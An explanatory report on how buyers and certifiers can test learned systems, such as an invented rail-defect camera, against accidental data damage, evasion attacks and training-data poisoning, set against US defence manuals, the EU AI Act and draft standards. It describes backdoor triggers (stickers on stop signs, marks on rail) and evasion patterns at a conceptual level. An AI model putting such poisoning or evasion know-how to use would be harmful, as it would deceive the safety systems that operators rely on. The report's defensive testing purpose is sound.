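# Testing learned systems against corrupted data and adversarial inputs in procurement and certification

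## Damaged data, deliberate attacks and the purchase of a learned system

A learned system is a product whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model fitted to data. Spam filters and number-plate readers usually work this way, as do many cameras that look for damaged railway track. Nobody writes down the rules by which such a product decides, so buyers and certifiers cannot check them by reading the code and have to test the product instead. Testing with good data in favourable conditions is easier than finding out how the system behaves when weather, dirt or human error damages its data, or when somebody tampers with the data on purpose.

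### How a model learns, and from which data

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To teach one to sort photographs of rails, engineers feed it photographs already labelled "defect" or "sound". The function turns the pixels of each photograph into a score. A training program compares the score with the label, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next photographs. After many passes through the collection, the engineers freeze the parameters and choose a cut-off score above which a photograph is classed as "defect". No one specifies what a crack looks like. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes such models as often being black boxes and identifies the lack of test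 procedures for them as a significant source of risk wherever a failure would have grave consequences.

Developers divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on training data. They use validation data to compare versions of the model and choose settings that training does not adjust, such as how long to train. Finally, they use test data to measure the finished model independently. The European Union's AI Act defines all three sets along these lines, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows, and also defines "input data" as whatever the system receives in use. The amendment that the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament adopted in 2026 did not change these definitions. Buyers may misread the word "validation", which in most engineering means confirming that a product suits its purpose but here means a step in building it. A score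 on validation data tends to overstate a model's performance, because the developers picked the version that did well on those data.

The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), requires test data to be disjoint from training and validation data. Footage of railway track takes some care to divide this way, because successive frames show the same piece of rail from slightly different positions. If some of those frames are used for training and others for testing, the test partly measures the model's recall of track in its training data. To avoid this, Miltiadous (2025), in *Leveraging Autonomous Train Operation Cameras for Rail Track Monitoring*, a master's thesis from Leiden University on detecting rail defects in footage from forward-facing train cameras, kept all the frames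 from each of 71 track sequences in the same set.

### An invented purchase

One invented purchase serves as the example throughout. A railway operator buys a camera system that marks photographs of rail as "defect" or "sound". The system must find 95% of the defects in clean photographs. The supplier trains the model on 200,000 photographs, 40,000 of which come from a subcontractor. The operator has another 3,000 photographs of defects as a held-back test set, meaning test data that the supplier has never seen and that someone else keeps.

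To meet the target, the system must find the defect in at least 2,850 of those 3,000 photographs. The operator is right to count defects found rather than measure overall accuracy, because defects are rare. If one photograph in a thousand shows a defect, a system that labels every photograph "sound" is 99.9% accurate but finds no defects. However, the held-back set contains only photographs of defects, so a system that labelled everything "defect" would score 100%. To measure false alarms, the operator also needs photographs of sound rail.

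A training set of 200,000 photographs is large by the standards of published research. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) surveyed 68 studies and identified 32 datasets. The largest collection of track photographs among them has about 28,150 pictures, all of rail joints, and is not public. The largest public collections of rail-surface photographs have around 5,000. An operator in this position could not easily gather a comparable training set from open sources, so it depends on what the supplier and the subcontractor collected and how carefully they did it.

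### Accident and intent, in use and in training

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace unwanted changes in a model's output to causes that are either adversarial or accidental, and that act on the model, on its inputs or on its training data. For the two kinds of data this gives four cases, which look like this on the railway:

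| | Photographs the system receives in use | Photographs the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| **By accident** | Fog or a dirty lens hides a crack | An inspector labels a cracked rail "sound" |
| **On purpose** | A repair contractor paints a pattern on the rail that makes the system miss bad work | Someone at the subcontractor adds pictures of cracked rail with a small yellow mark, all labelled "sound" |

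A corrupted input is one damaged accidentally by fog, noise, a dirty lens or a missing field. Undamaged inputs can also cause accidental problems. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images may be better, but they differ from the ones the model learned from, so its outputs can change. A new camera on an inspection train could have the same effect.

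An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the system err. Smith and colleagues show a T-shirt with a designed pattern that lets its wearer evade a program for detecting people. To find such a pattern, an attacker can try small changes, see how each affects the model's output, and keep those that move it closer to an error. The resulting input need not resemble natural damage, and a person may see nothing suspicious in it.

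Most errors in training data are unintentional. People supply the labels, and people disagree. *LPCAN* (2026), a paper on detecting rail-surface defects, describes manual visual inspection as prone to subjective variation. Small defects are even harder to label. *Transformer-Based Indirect Structural Health Monitoring of Rail Infrastructure* (2025) deals with faults of roughly 2 to 10 centimetres, which on-board train instruments are meant to detect, and treats labelling them completely and accurately across a large network as prohibitively expensive. The labels are called "ground truth", which implies that they are correct, but ISO/IEC attaches a note to the term warning that labels do not always match the real world.

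Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of the data from which a model learns. Some attackers only want to make the model perform worse. A subtler attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Smith and colleagues give the example of a road sign. The attacker adds to the training data pictures of stop signs that carry a sticker, labelled, for example, as speed limit signs. The model learns to read ordinary stop signs correctly but to read any with the sticker as speed limit signs. Anyone who puts the sticker on a real stop sign can then make the model misread it.

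The sticker and the T-shirt call for different checks, even though the attacks look similar. The T-shirt exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, so inspecting the training data would reveal nothing. The sticker works because somebody planted a weakness, and evidence of that may be in the data, in this example among the subcontractor's 40,000 photographs. Smith and colleagues also point out that an intruder could swap the saved model file or change the cut-off score. Such attacks need no doctored photographs, and tests built around the four cases may well miss them.

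### Why a good score on clean data settles so little

A test score is an average over the photographs in the test. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the photographs taken in service are foggy, and that the system finds a share *c* of the defects in clean pictures and a share *f* in foggy ones. If defects turn up equally often in both, the share it finds overall is

(1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *f*.

A test on clean photographs measures *c*, the share of defects the system finds in them, but not *f*, the share it finds in foggy photographs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If *c* is 95% and one photograph in ten is foggy, the system finds 94.5% of all defects when *f* is 90%, but 86.5% when *f* is 10%. Testing on more clean photographs would make the estimate of *c* more precise but would not help estimate *f*.

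In railway research, Bouketta and colleagues list image classifiers with reported accuracies as high as 99%, but they found that models tested on laboratory or simulated data often gave optimistic results that did not carry over to trains in service. They also caution that no single figure for this gap is reliable, because nearly every study uses its own data and its own definition of a fault. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Kurniasari, Hanifah and Sofi, 2025) argues that defect detection on magnetic tiles needs evaluation beyond clean images, and reports tests on pictures with added noise, blur, extra brightness and reduced contrast at five levels of severity.

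Averages are an even poorer guide to deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for a photograph on which the system fails instead of drawing one at random. In *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated rain, snow and fog and combined them with two "black-box" attacks of their own design, which work without access to the model's inner workings. Recall, the share of real targets that the model finds, fell by an average of 90.18% under the weather effects and the first attack, and by 61.90% under the weather effects and the second. Their models had to find track, not defects, and the figures combine the effects of weather and attack, so nobody should apply them to the invented camera system. The difference between the two attacks is more useful, because it shows that how robust a system looks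 depends on which attack the tester tried, and a supplier who tries a weak one will get a reassuring result.

Wrong labels do a different kind of damage because they can appear in the test data as well as the training data. Suppose inspectors overlook one defect in ten, always of the same faint kind, and the model has learned to miss the same ones. The operator's 3,000 photographs contain only defects that somebody noticed. The system could find 95% of those and still find only 85.5% of all the defects on the line (0.9 × 0.95). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, advises that a test set should be representative of the data set as a whole. That advice is sound, but it does not solve this problem, because a representative sample of mislabelled data contains the same errors.

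The Leiden thesis illustrates how a good score can leave a system's reliability uncertain. Miltiadous reports 0.993 out of 1 on test data that the model had not seen in training. The measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a model finds more defects and raises fewer false alarms across all possible cut-offs. The result is excellent, but the sample was small, since the whole collection had 1,610 image patches and the test used only part of it. Performance also varied when Miltiadous divided the data in other ways, and he recommends expert-verified labels and trials in more operating conditions before anyone relies on the method.

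A clean test reveals least about a backdoor. If none of the 3,000 photographs contains the yellow mark, the test never triggers the hidden behaviour, and a poisoned model can score as well as an unpoisoned one. A competent attacker will want the clean score to be high, because a supplier would discard a model that failed on ordinary pictures. The operator still needs the clean test, since a system that scores below 95% under good conditions is not worth testing under worse conditions.

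### Who decides what, and when

In procurement, a buyer decides whether to take a particular product from a particular supplier for its own use, at what price and on what terms. In certification, an assessor decides whether a product meets stated requirements, whoever buys it. The supplier builds or sells the system and normally holds most of the evidence about it. The assessor, typically a test agency or certification body, judges that evidence and is neither the supplier nor the user. Under the AI Act, the supplier will usually be the "provider", the buyer the "deployer" and the assessor a "conformity assessment body". The Act also uses "operator" as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and others, a sense unrelated to operating a railway. A certificate can save the buyer some work, but it may be based on conditions quite unlike those on the buyer's own lines.

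Smith and colleagues want the assessing team to be independent of the system's developers and future users, so that its members can report bad news without fearing for their careers or working relationships. They also rate the training and evaluation data as critical, meaning that a team cannot satisfactorily assess either the model's performance or its resistance to attack without them.

Tests can take place at several points in a purchase. GAO divides federal buying in the United States into phases before, during and after the award of a contract. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies, advises buyers to seek demonstrations and tests before the award, in conditions close to those of actual use where practicable. It also calls for them to monitor performance after the award. The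 railway operator could follow the same order by having competing systems sort a small set of its photographs before choosing one, running the chosen system on the 3,000 held-back photographs before accepting delivery, and then checking results in service, with a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Most of this has to be in the contract before anyone signs it, including the operator's right to examine the subcontractor's 40,000 photographs. A supplier that has already won the business has little reason to grant such access later. Buyers could learn from one another, but GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. GAO concluded that they were therefore missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on data rights and testing requirements.

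## What laws, rules and standards require

Before the railway operator writes its own test terms, it needs to know which tests it or its supplier must run anyway. Several laws, official manuals and standards name the relevant attacks, and one manual requires American military systems to be tested against them. None of the documents now in force sets a pass mark, such as the share of defects that a system must still find in fog or under attack.

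These documents differ in legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope. An official manual binds the organisation that issued it and applies to suppliers through their contracts. A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Drafts bind nobody, but they show buyers what they may soon be able to demand.

### Attack tests for American military systems

The most explicit requirement comes from the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War. Its Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual binds every part of the department, including the armed services and defence agencies, when acquiring systems that contain AI or act autonomously. A supplier's duties come from its contract, in which the department can demand, for example, access to training data.

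The manual covers operational tests and live fire tests. Operational tests show whether a system does its job in realistic conditions when its intended users operate it. Live fire tests show whether it can survive an attack and, for weapons, whether it is lethal enough. Attacks on learned systems fall under live fire testing, which must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the additional ways to attack a system through its data, model and sensors.

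A buyer who borrows this list should first check how the manual defines its terms. Data poisoning covers manipulation of validation and test data as well as training data. Someone who swapped the hardest of the operator's 3,000 held-back photographs for easier ones would therefore be poisoning data, even though the model would not change. Interrogation means querying a system to get information out of it, which can help an attacker prepare a more serious attack. Evasion means deceiving a system so that it gives inaccurate results or fails to do its job. The repair contractor's painted pattern is a clear example of evasion.

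The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which many AI systems do in normal use. Security specialists use the word for an attack in which someone copies a model, or recovers its training data, by studying its answers. A tester who followed the glossary could therefore report an extraction test without having attempted such an attack.

The manual requires the attacks in survivability testing, but for the model on its own it lists performance under adversarial attack only as something testers "may" evaluate. It covers accidental damage in less detail. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and the rules on test data allow erroneous inputs, but the manual prescribes no test with fog, noise or a dirty lens.

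The manual also sets no threshold. Each programme must choose metrics, such as accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall, and define the required values when it writes its requirements. A programme with a low enough requirement could therefore run every attack on the list and pass a system that fails most of them. Senior officials might object to such a requirement, but the manual contains no figure they could cite.

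The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the rail camera does. It does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) or "other advanced types of AI", though the department intends to update it when test procedures for these have matured. A military buyer of a chatbot therefore cannot rely on this manual to make poisoning or evasion tests compulsory. The exclusion of generative AI is not entirely consistent, because test plans must also allow for hallucinations, which the glossary describes as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

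Manual 5000.101 was still in force in July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries dated as late as 10 July 2026 and still includes the manual, with no change recorded since it took effect.

A second manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), numbered 5000.103, took effect on 25 February 2026. It covers tests that engineers run while a system is still being developed, when faults are cheaper to fix, and does not replace operational or survivability tests. It applies more widely than the 2024 manual, covering all the department's systems, including prototypes and older systems that undergo changes, with no exception for generative AI.

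It is vaguer, however, about attacks against learned systems. A table of places where an attacker might get in has a row for AI, which tells test planners to "consider" poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics "and other attacks", and model extraction. Evasion does not appear by name. Another table describes 26 types of cyber test, from penetration tests to bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws), none of them specific to AI. The closest is threat hunting, which can include feeding a system large numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to set off a hidden trigger. The description is about malicious software, so a team would have to adapt the method to look for a backdoor in a trained model.

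The newer manual is more useful for its rules of conduct. The test team must be independent of the developers. The team may not leave a component out of the plan, or change the plan, because it knows the component will fail. If a cyber performance requirement is impossible to measure or test, the working group that plans the tests must recommend changing it. A railway operator could copy these rules into its contract almost word for word. They make it harder to hide a bad result, but they do not set how good a system has to be.

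### Rules that American suppliers are waiting for

Congress has told the department to go further and place security duties on its contractors. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, became law on 18 December 2025 and requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning (which the section treats as a supply-chain risk), "adversarial tampering" with AI systems, theft, insider threats and continuous monitoring.

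The section's definition of the technology to be protected includes the finished system, the model's parameters, the data used in development and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. An attacker who altered the evaluation software would therefore be tampering with a protected item, just like one who altered the model.

None of this requires a supplier to run a particular test. The Secretary must develop the framework and then amend the defence procurement rules, or "take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow it. Any requirements must suit the technology and each contractor's work. The Secretary also has to weigh the security benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development, which gives suppliers an argument against expensive tests.

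The framework has no deadline. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the section requires only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published after that date, argues that the framework's content now matters more than the report about it. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, calls for a department-wide policy on AI security, with a report due by 31 August 2026.

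The basis for the framework is also unsettled. Section 1513 requires the department to build it, as far as feasible, on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive government information. In July 2026 the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have made outside assessments compulsory that autumn. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department then received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform. In the meantime, the department relies on contractors' own assessments and selected government checks.

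CMMC would be an awkward basis for testing learned systems even if it were running smoothly. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference that the scheme was all about data and contained nothing on making a production line resilient to cyber attack. She also objected that an assessment records a contractor's security at a single point in time. Harper reports these as criticisms of the present scheme for ordinary contractors, but they apply more strongly to AI, because a supplier may guard its files perfectly and still deliver a model that a painted rail can fool. If the framework is to deal with that risk, somebody will have to add product tests to CMMC, which was designed to check companies.

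In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, proposed an AI clause for civilian agencies. The draft dealt mainly with where systems come from, what the government may use them for and who controls its data, rather than with testing how they behave on corrupted or adversarial inputs. A proposal creates no duties, so a federal buyer should check whether the actual contract contains the clause, and which version.

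### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

In the European Union, the duty falls mainly on suppliers. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment or managing road traffic, and systems that act as safety components in certain regulated products. The Act excludes systems intended exclusively for military purposes, so a European defence ministry that wanted attack tests would have to require them itself.

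Paragraph 1 of the article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

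Article 15 states the result a provider must achieve but doesn't prescribe a test. The Act's article on risk management requires the provider to test a high-risk system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The Act lets the provider choose those thresholds. For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

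The instructions for a high-risk system must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested it, along with any known circumstances that could affect those levels. A buyer can compare these figures with its own needs if the provider describes the tests well enough. For example, a score of 92% for robustness to weather would be of little use to a railway that didn't know the type and severity of the weather tested.

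These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council and the Parliament adopted an amendment that year postponing them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

The rail camera may never come directly under Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not railways. The Act also lists the EU's directive on rail interoperability, but among product laws to which Article 15 does not apply directly. For these products, EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write future technical rules. The operator can still use the wording of Article 15 in its contract, and the supplier could hardly object that the demands were unusual, but the operator should not assume that the law already imposes them.

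### Robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties

Machine learning researchers commonly use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the AI Act appears to treat the two separately. In their analysis of Article 15, Nolte, Rateike and Finck connect paragraph 4 with accidental disturbances and paragraph 5 with deliberate ones, and conclude that both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. On this reading, a camera that misses a crack because of fog has a robustness problem, while one that misses it because of a painted pattern has a cybersecurity problem.

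The wording of the article supports them. Paragraph 5 covers adversarial inputs and poisoning, and it is the only paragraph that mentions third parties who try to alter a system. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, describes "technical robustness" as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so the boundary between the paragraphs is less firm than their numbering suggests.

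The two paragraphs set different standards. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, whereas the measures against attackers must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Taken literally, the Act could demand more protection against faults than against attacks. But paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of both, which weighs against that reading. A provider could reasonably argue for either interpretation when deciding how much testing to pay for.

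Some cases also don't fit neatly into either paragraph. A yellow mark on a rail may be a paint spill or a deliberate trigger, and nobody can tell which from the photograph. Cui and colleagues tested track-detection models under simulated weather and attacks together, a combination that belongs to both paragraphs. Someone the subcontractor employs to label photographs may not be an "unauthorised third party". One can answer that nobody authorised that person to label cracked rail as sound, but a supplier's lawyer might not agree.

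The operator can avoid most of these arguments by specifying which changes to the photographs or training data the supplier must test, and how severe they should be, whatever their cause. The supplier's duty to test should not depend on whether a particular mark counts as a fault or an attack. The operator still has to consider intent when choosing the tests, because an attacker, unlike the weather, searches for the worst case.

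### The European standards behind the law

Article 15 is too general for an engineer to work from, so the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for technical standards to support the Act. Following them is voluntary, but a system that complies with one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so complying with a draft is not enough.

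CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282, supports paragraph 5. It went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, with a warning on the cover that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. The draft is meant for high-risk systems, but its introduction allows it to be used for other systems, so the railway operator could refer to the final version even if Article 15 never applies to its camera.

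The contents list of the future standard includes a clause on measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each problem, the clause has separate parts on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, in the same order as Article 15. The next clause covers verification and testing. It has parts on poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and "red-team" tests, in which a team plays the attacker. The part on adversarial attacks covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Another part covers which events in a system's life trigger testing.

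Part 11.9 of the draft covers acceptance criteria. It starts on the same page as the next clause, so it can hardly be longer than a page. The public sample ends well before this part, so a buyer would have to obtain the full draft to find out whether it sets values or leaves them to the provider. According to its scope, the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but objective criteria need not be numbers that suit every system.

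According to the introduction, techniques for securing AI are not equally mature for all types of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also state that the draft offers no guarantee against every possible attack. This is realistic, but providers that declare conformity with the finished standard may have run quite different sets of tests. A buyer should ask for the justifications as well as the declaration.

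The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The AI Act refers to inputs designed to make a model err, with no limit on the size of the change. A pattern painted along a metre of rail is not small, so somebody could claim that it falls outside the draft's definition. The draft's broader term, "model evasion", seems to include the pattern, since the term covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. A contract that required tests only with "adversarial examples" might therefore leave out painted patterns, the most practical attack on the railway.

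The definition of "data poisoning" also varies. In the draft, the term also covers data that a system uses or looks up while in operation, whereas in the American manual it also covers validation and test data. A supplier could meet a requirement under one definition but not the other, so the operator should list the data sets it wants covered.

prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness, the subject of paragraph 4. It is the second part of a series on trustworthy AI, whose first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still a draft in early 2026, so anyone citing it in a contract should first check its current status and number. The division into two standards follows the division in Article 15. A supplier could assign fog to one team and painted patterns to another, each with its own standard, and leave nobody responsible for painted patterns in fog.

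ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published another European standard, EN 304 223, at the end of 2025. It sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, including generative ones, and applies to anyone who adopts it or accepts it in a contract. Developers must test the security of a model or system before releasing it, and the organisation that operates the system must test it before deployment, with the developer's support. The standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

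EN 304 223 is therefore the easiest of the European texts for the railway operator to use now, and it makes the operator responsible for part of the testing. It sets a baseline for security practice but no minimum score under attack. It is also separate from the standards that the Commission requested for Article 15, so complying with it does not give a provider the presumption described above.

### Aviation

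Aviation is further ahead than rail in turning the AI Act into rules for its own products. Article 15 does not apply directly to either sector, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to work the Act's requirements into aviation rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them. It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply these to particular fields of aviation. Neither proposal creates new duties until EASA or the Commission adopts final texts.

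In its earlier guidance on machine learning, on which the proposal builds, EASA expects an applicant to define the range of conditions in which a learned system will operate and to show that the model remains stable and robust across that range. This suits an aircraft or a railway better than a universal figure would, because a landing aid and a maintenance-scheduling tool can tolerate very different error rates. The applicant proposes the metrics and targets, but the authority can reject them. In many high-risk uses under the AI Act, by contrast, providers assess themselves.

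The industry bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have been preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that sets out a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. They had not published it when EASA issued its first proposal. A process standard specifies which steps an applicant should take and what evidence to keep. It can make a threshold easier to justify, but someone still has to decide how many missed runways or cracks are too many.

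### Who sets the threshold

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status | Tests or evidence it requires | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | Parts of the US department that acquire AI-enabled or autonomous systems | In force since December 2024; unchanged on the July 2026 list | Poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction in survivability tests; not for generative AI or reinforcement learning | The acquisition programme |
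| Department of War, Manual 5000.103 | All parts of the US department, for all systems | In force since February 2026 | Cyber tests during development; planners must "consider" poisoning and model extraction | The acquisition programme |
| U.S. Congress, section 1513 | The Secretary of Defense now; contractors once procurement rules follow | Law since December 2025; no deadline for the framework | No named test; the framework must cover poisoning and tampering | Left to the department |
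| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to faults and attacks; no named test | The provider |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Nobody while it is a draft | Out for comment from May 2026 | Parts on poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests | Depends on the final acceptance criteria |
| prEN 18229-2 | Nobody while it is a draft | Draft in early 2026 | Covers accuracy and robustness | Depends on the final text |
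| ETSI EN 304 223 | Those who adopt it or accept it in a contract | Published at the end of 2025 | Security tests before release and before deployment | The developer and the organisation that operates the system |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Nobody while it is a proposal | First of two planned proposals | Evidence of robustness across the stated operating conditions | The applicant, subject to the authority's approval |

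## Writing a requirement that can be failed

Since nothing now in force sets a pass mark, the railway operator has to write its own. "The system shall be robust" is useless as a pass mark because no test result could contradict it. If the camera missed half the cracks in fog, the supplier could answer that the fog was unusually thick. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make the same complaint about research papers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A claim that a model resists attack means little unless an experiment could prove it wrong, which requires the claim to state which attacks it covers.

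A draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, describes much of the necessary work for neural networks. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Voting closed on 28 April 2026, and StandICT, a European catalogue of standards work, still listed the document as a draft in September 2026. According to its cover, nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. A contract signed now should therefore include the necessary methods in its own text instead of requiring "compliance with ISO/IEC 24029-3".

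### The operating domain and the damage in it

The operating domain comes first, because it determines which failures count. ISO/IEC's draft treats a domain as a bounded region of the inputs a system could receive, described by attributes such as weather or lighting. For the rail camera, the attributes might be line type, train speed, light, weather and camera model. Each attribute needs a measurable limit, such as "fog with visibility of at least 100 metres" rather than just "fog".

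Conditions outside the limits still matter. In the draft's example, a buyer of a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany may want to know how well it recognises Austrian German. The rail camera will eventually encounter fog thicker than its limit. The operator can require the system to report such a photograph as unusable, so that an inspector goes to look, but can't reasonably require it to find cracks nobody could see. The draft accepts this kind of organisational measure as a way to achieve robustness, provided the tester checks how reliably the system detects the condition.

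A system can also end up outside its domain when the proportions of familiar conditions change. If the operator tests with fog in one photograph out of ten and then runs the train mainly in November, when fog is more common, the results can get worse even if no single photograph is unusual.

Engineers can list the types of damage by breaking down the domain, for example dividing weather into rain, snow and fog. They can also start from failures on existing inspection trains, which may reveal problems they might not have predicted, such as grease from one type of wheel lubricator. ISO/IEC's draft uses both methods and requires a description of how strong each disturbance can be and how much it varies. Testers must then examine each disturbance separately where possible, as well as "meaningful combinations".

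Limiting the requirement to "meaningful" combinations of damage greatly reduces the number of tests. Testing six kinds of damage separately at five levels of severity takes 30 tests. Those six kinds form 15 pairs, and testing each pair at every combination of levels would take another 375. The operator might choose to test fog with a dirty lens, since winter brings both, and skip fog with strong sunlight.

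### The attacker

A list of conditions is enough to describe weather, but a deliberate attack also needs a threat model, which states what the attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 100-2 E2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a common vocabulary for the first three.

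For models that classify or predict, the report divides attackers' goals into three groups. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, for example by producing so many false alarms that inspectors switch it off. An attack on integrity makes the system give the answer the attacker wants, as when the repair contractor paints a pattern over bad work. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data.

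Vassilev and colleagues also list six capabilities, which look like this on the railway:

| Capability in the NIST report | Example for the rail camera |
|---|---|
| Training data control | Someone at the subcontractor adds or alters photographs |
| Model control | An intruder replaces the saved model file |
| Testing data control | A contractor paints the rail before the train passes |
| Label limit | The attacker can supply photographs but cannot choose their labels |
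| Source code control | Someone alters the training program or a software library it uses |
| Query access | A contractor submits photographs and sees the system's answers |

"Testing data" here means the data a finished system receives in use, not the operator's held-back test set. "Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker. A backdoor usually requires control of both the training data and the testing data.

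The last part of the vocabulary describes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

The operator can now write its threat model in a few sentences. A repair contractor wants the system to mark defective repairs as "sound". The contractor knows which product the operator uses and sees the inspection results for its own repairs. It can paint the rail but cannot alter photographs or software, and it will not spend more on deceiving the camera than a proper repair would cost. The spending limit follows *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which argues that threat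 models should include costs because attackers choose the cheapest method that works. The operator needs a separate threat model and different tests for the subcontractor's employee.

The tester should know more than the contractor. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy, because attackers often discover how a defence works, and a system that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify them as a worst-case test.

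Few real systems appear to give outsiders the access that a white-box attack requires. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs to it. The figure rose to 34.6% when it included systems where outsiders could submit inputs without seeing the model. These percentages are rough because they are self-reports from volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' personal contacts, and a quarter did not answer all the questions about access. They suggest that an operator should ask its supplier who has access instead of assuming the best or the worst.

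The invented railway is more exposed to data poisoning than most of the companies in the survey. The subcontractor supplied 40,000 of the 200,000 training photographs, or 20%. Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered assume that the attacker can alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources.

NIST's report doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the system is used. Its taxonomy helps the operator describe an attack precisely, but the operator still has to decide how many successful attacks it can tolerate.

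### The perturbation set

The perturbation set makes these descriptions testable. For each photograph, it contains every altered version on which the system must still give the right answer. For fog, it might contain the photograph with simulated visibility anywhere from 100 to 500 metres. For the contractor, it might contain the photograph with any painted pattern that covers up to 10% of the visible rail surface and leaves the defect uncovered.

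The set also needs a condition that an inspector can still see the defect in the altered photograph. Otherwise a tester could paint over the crack and blame the system for missing something no human could have found.

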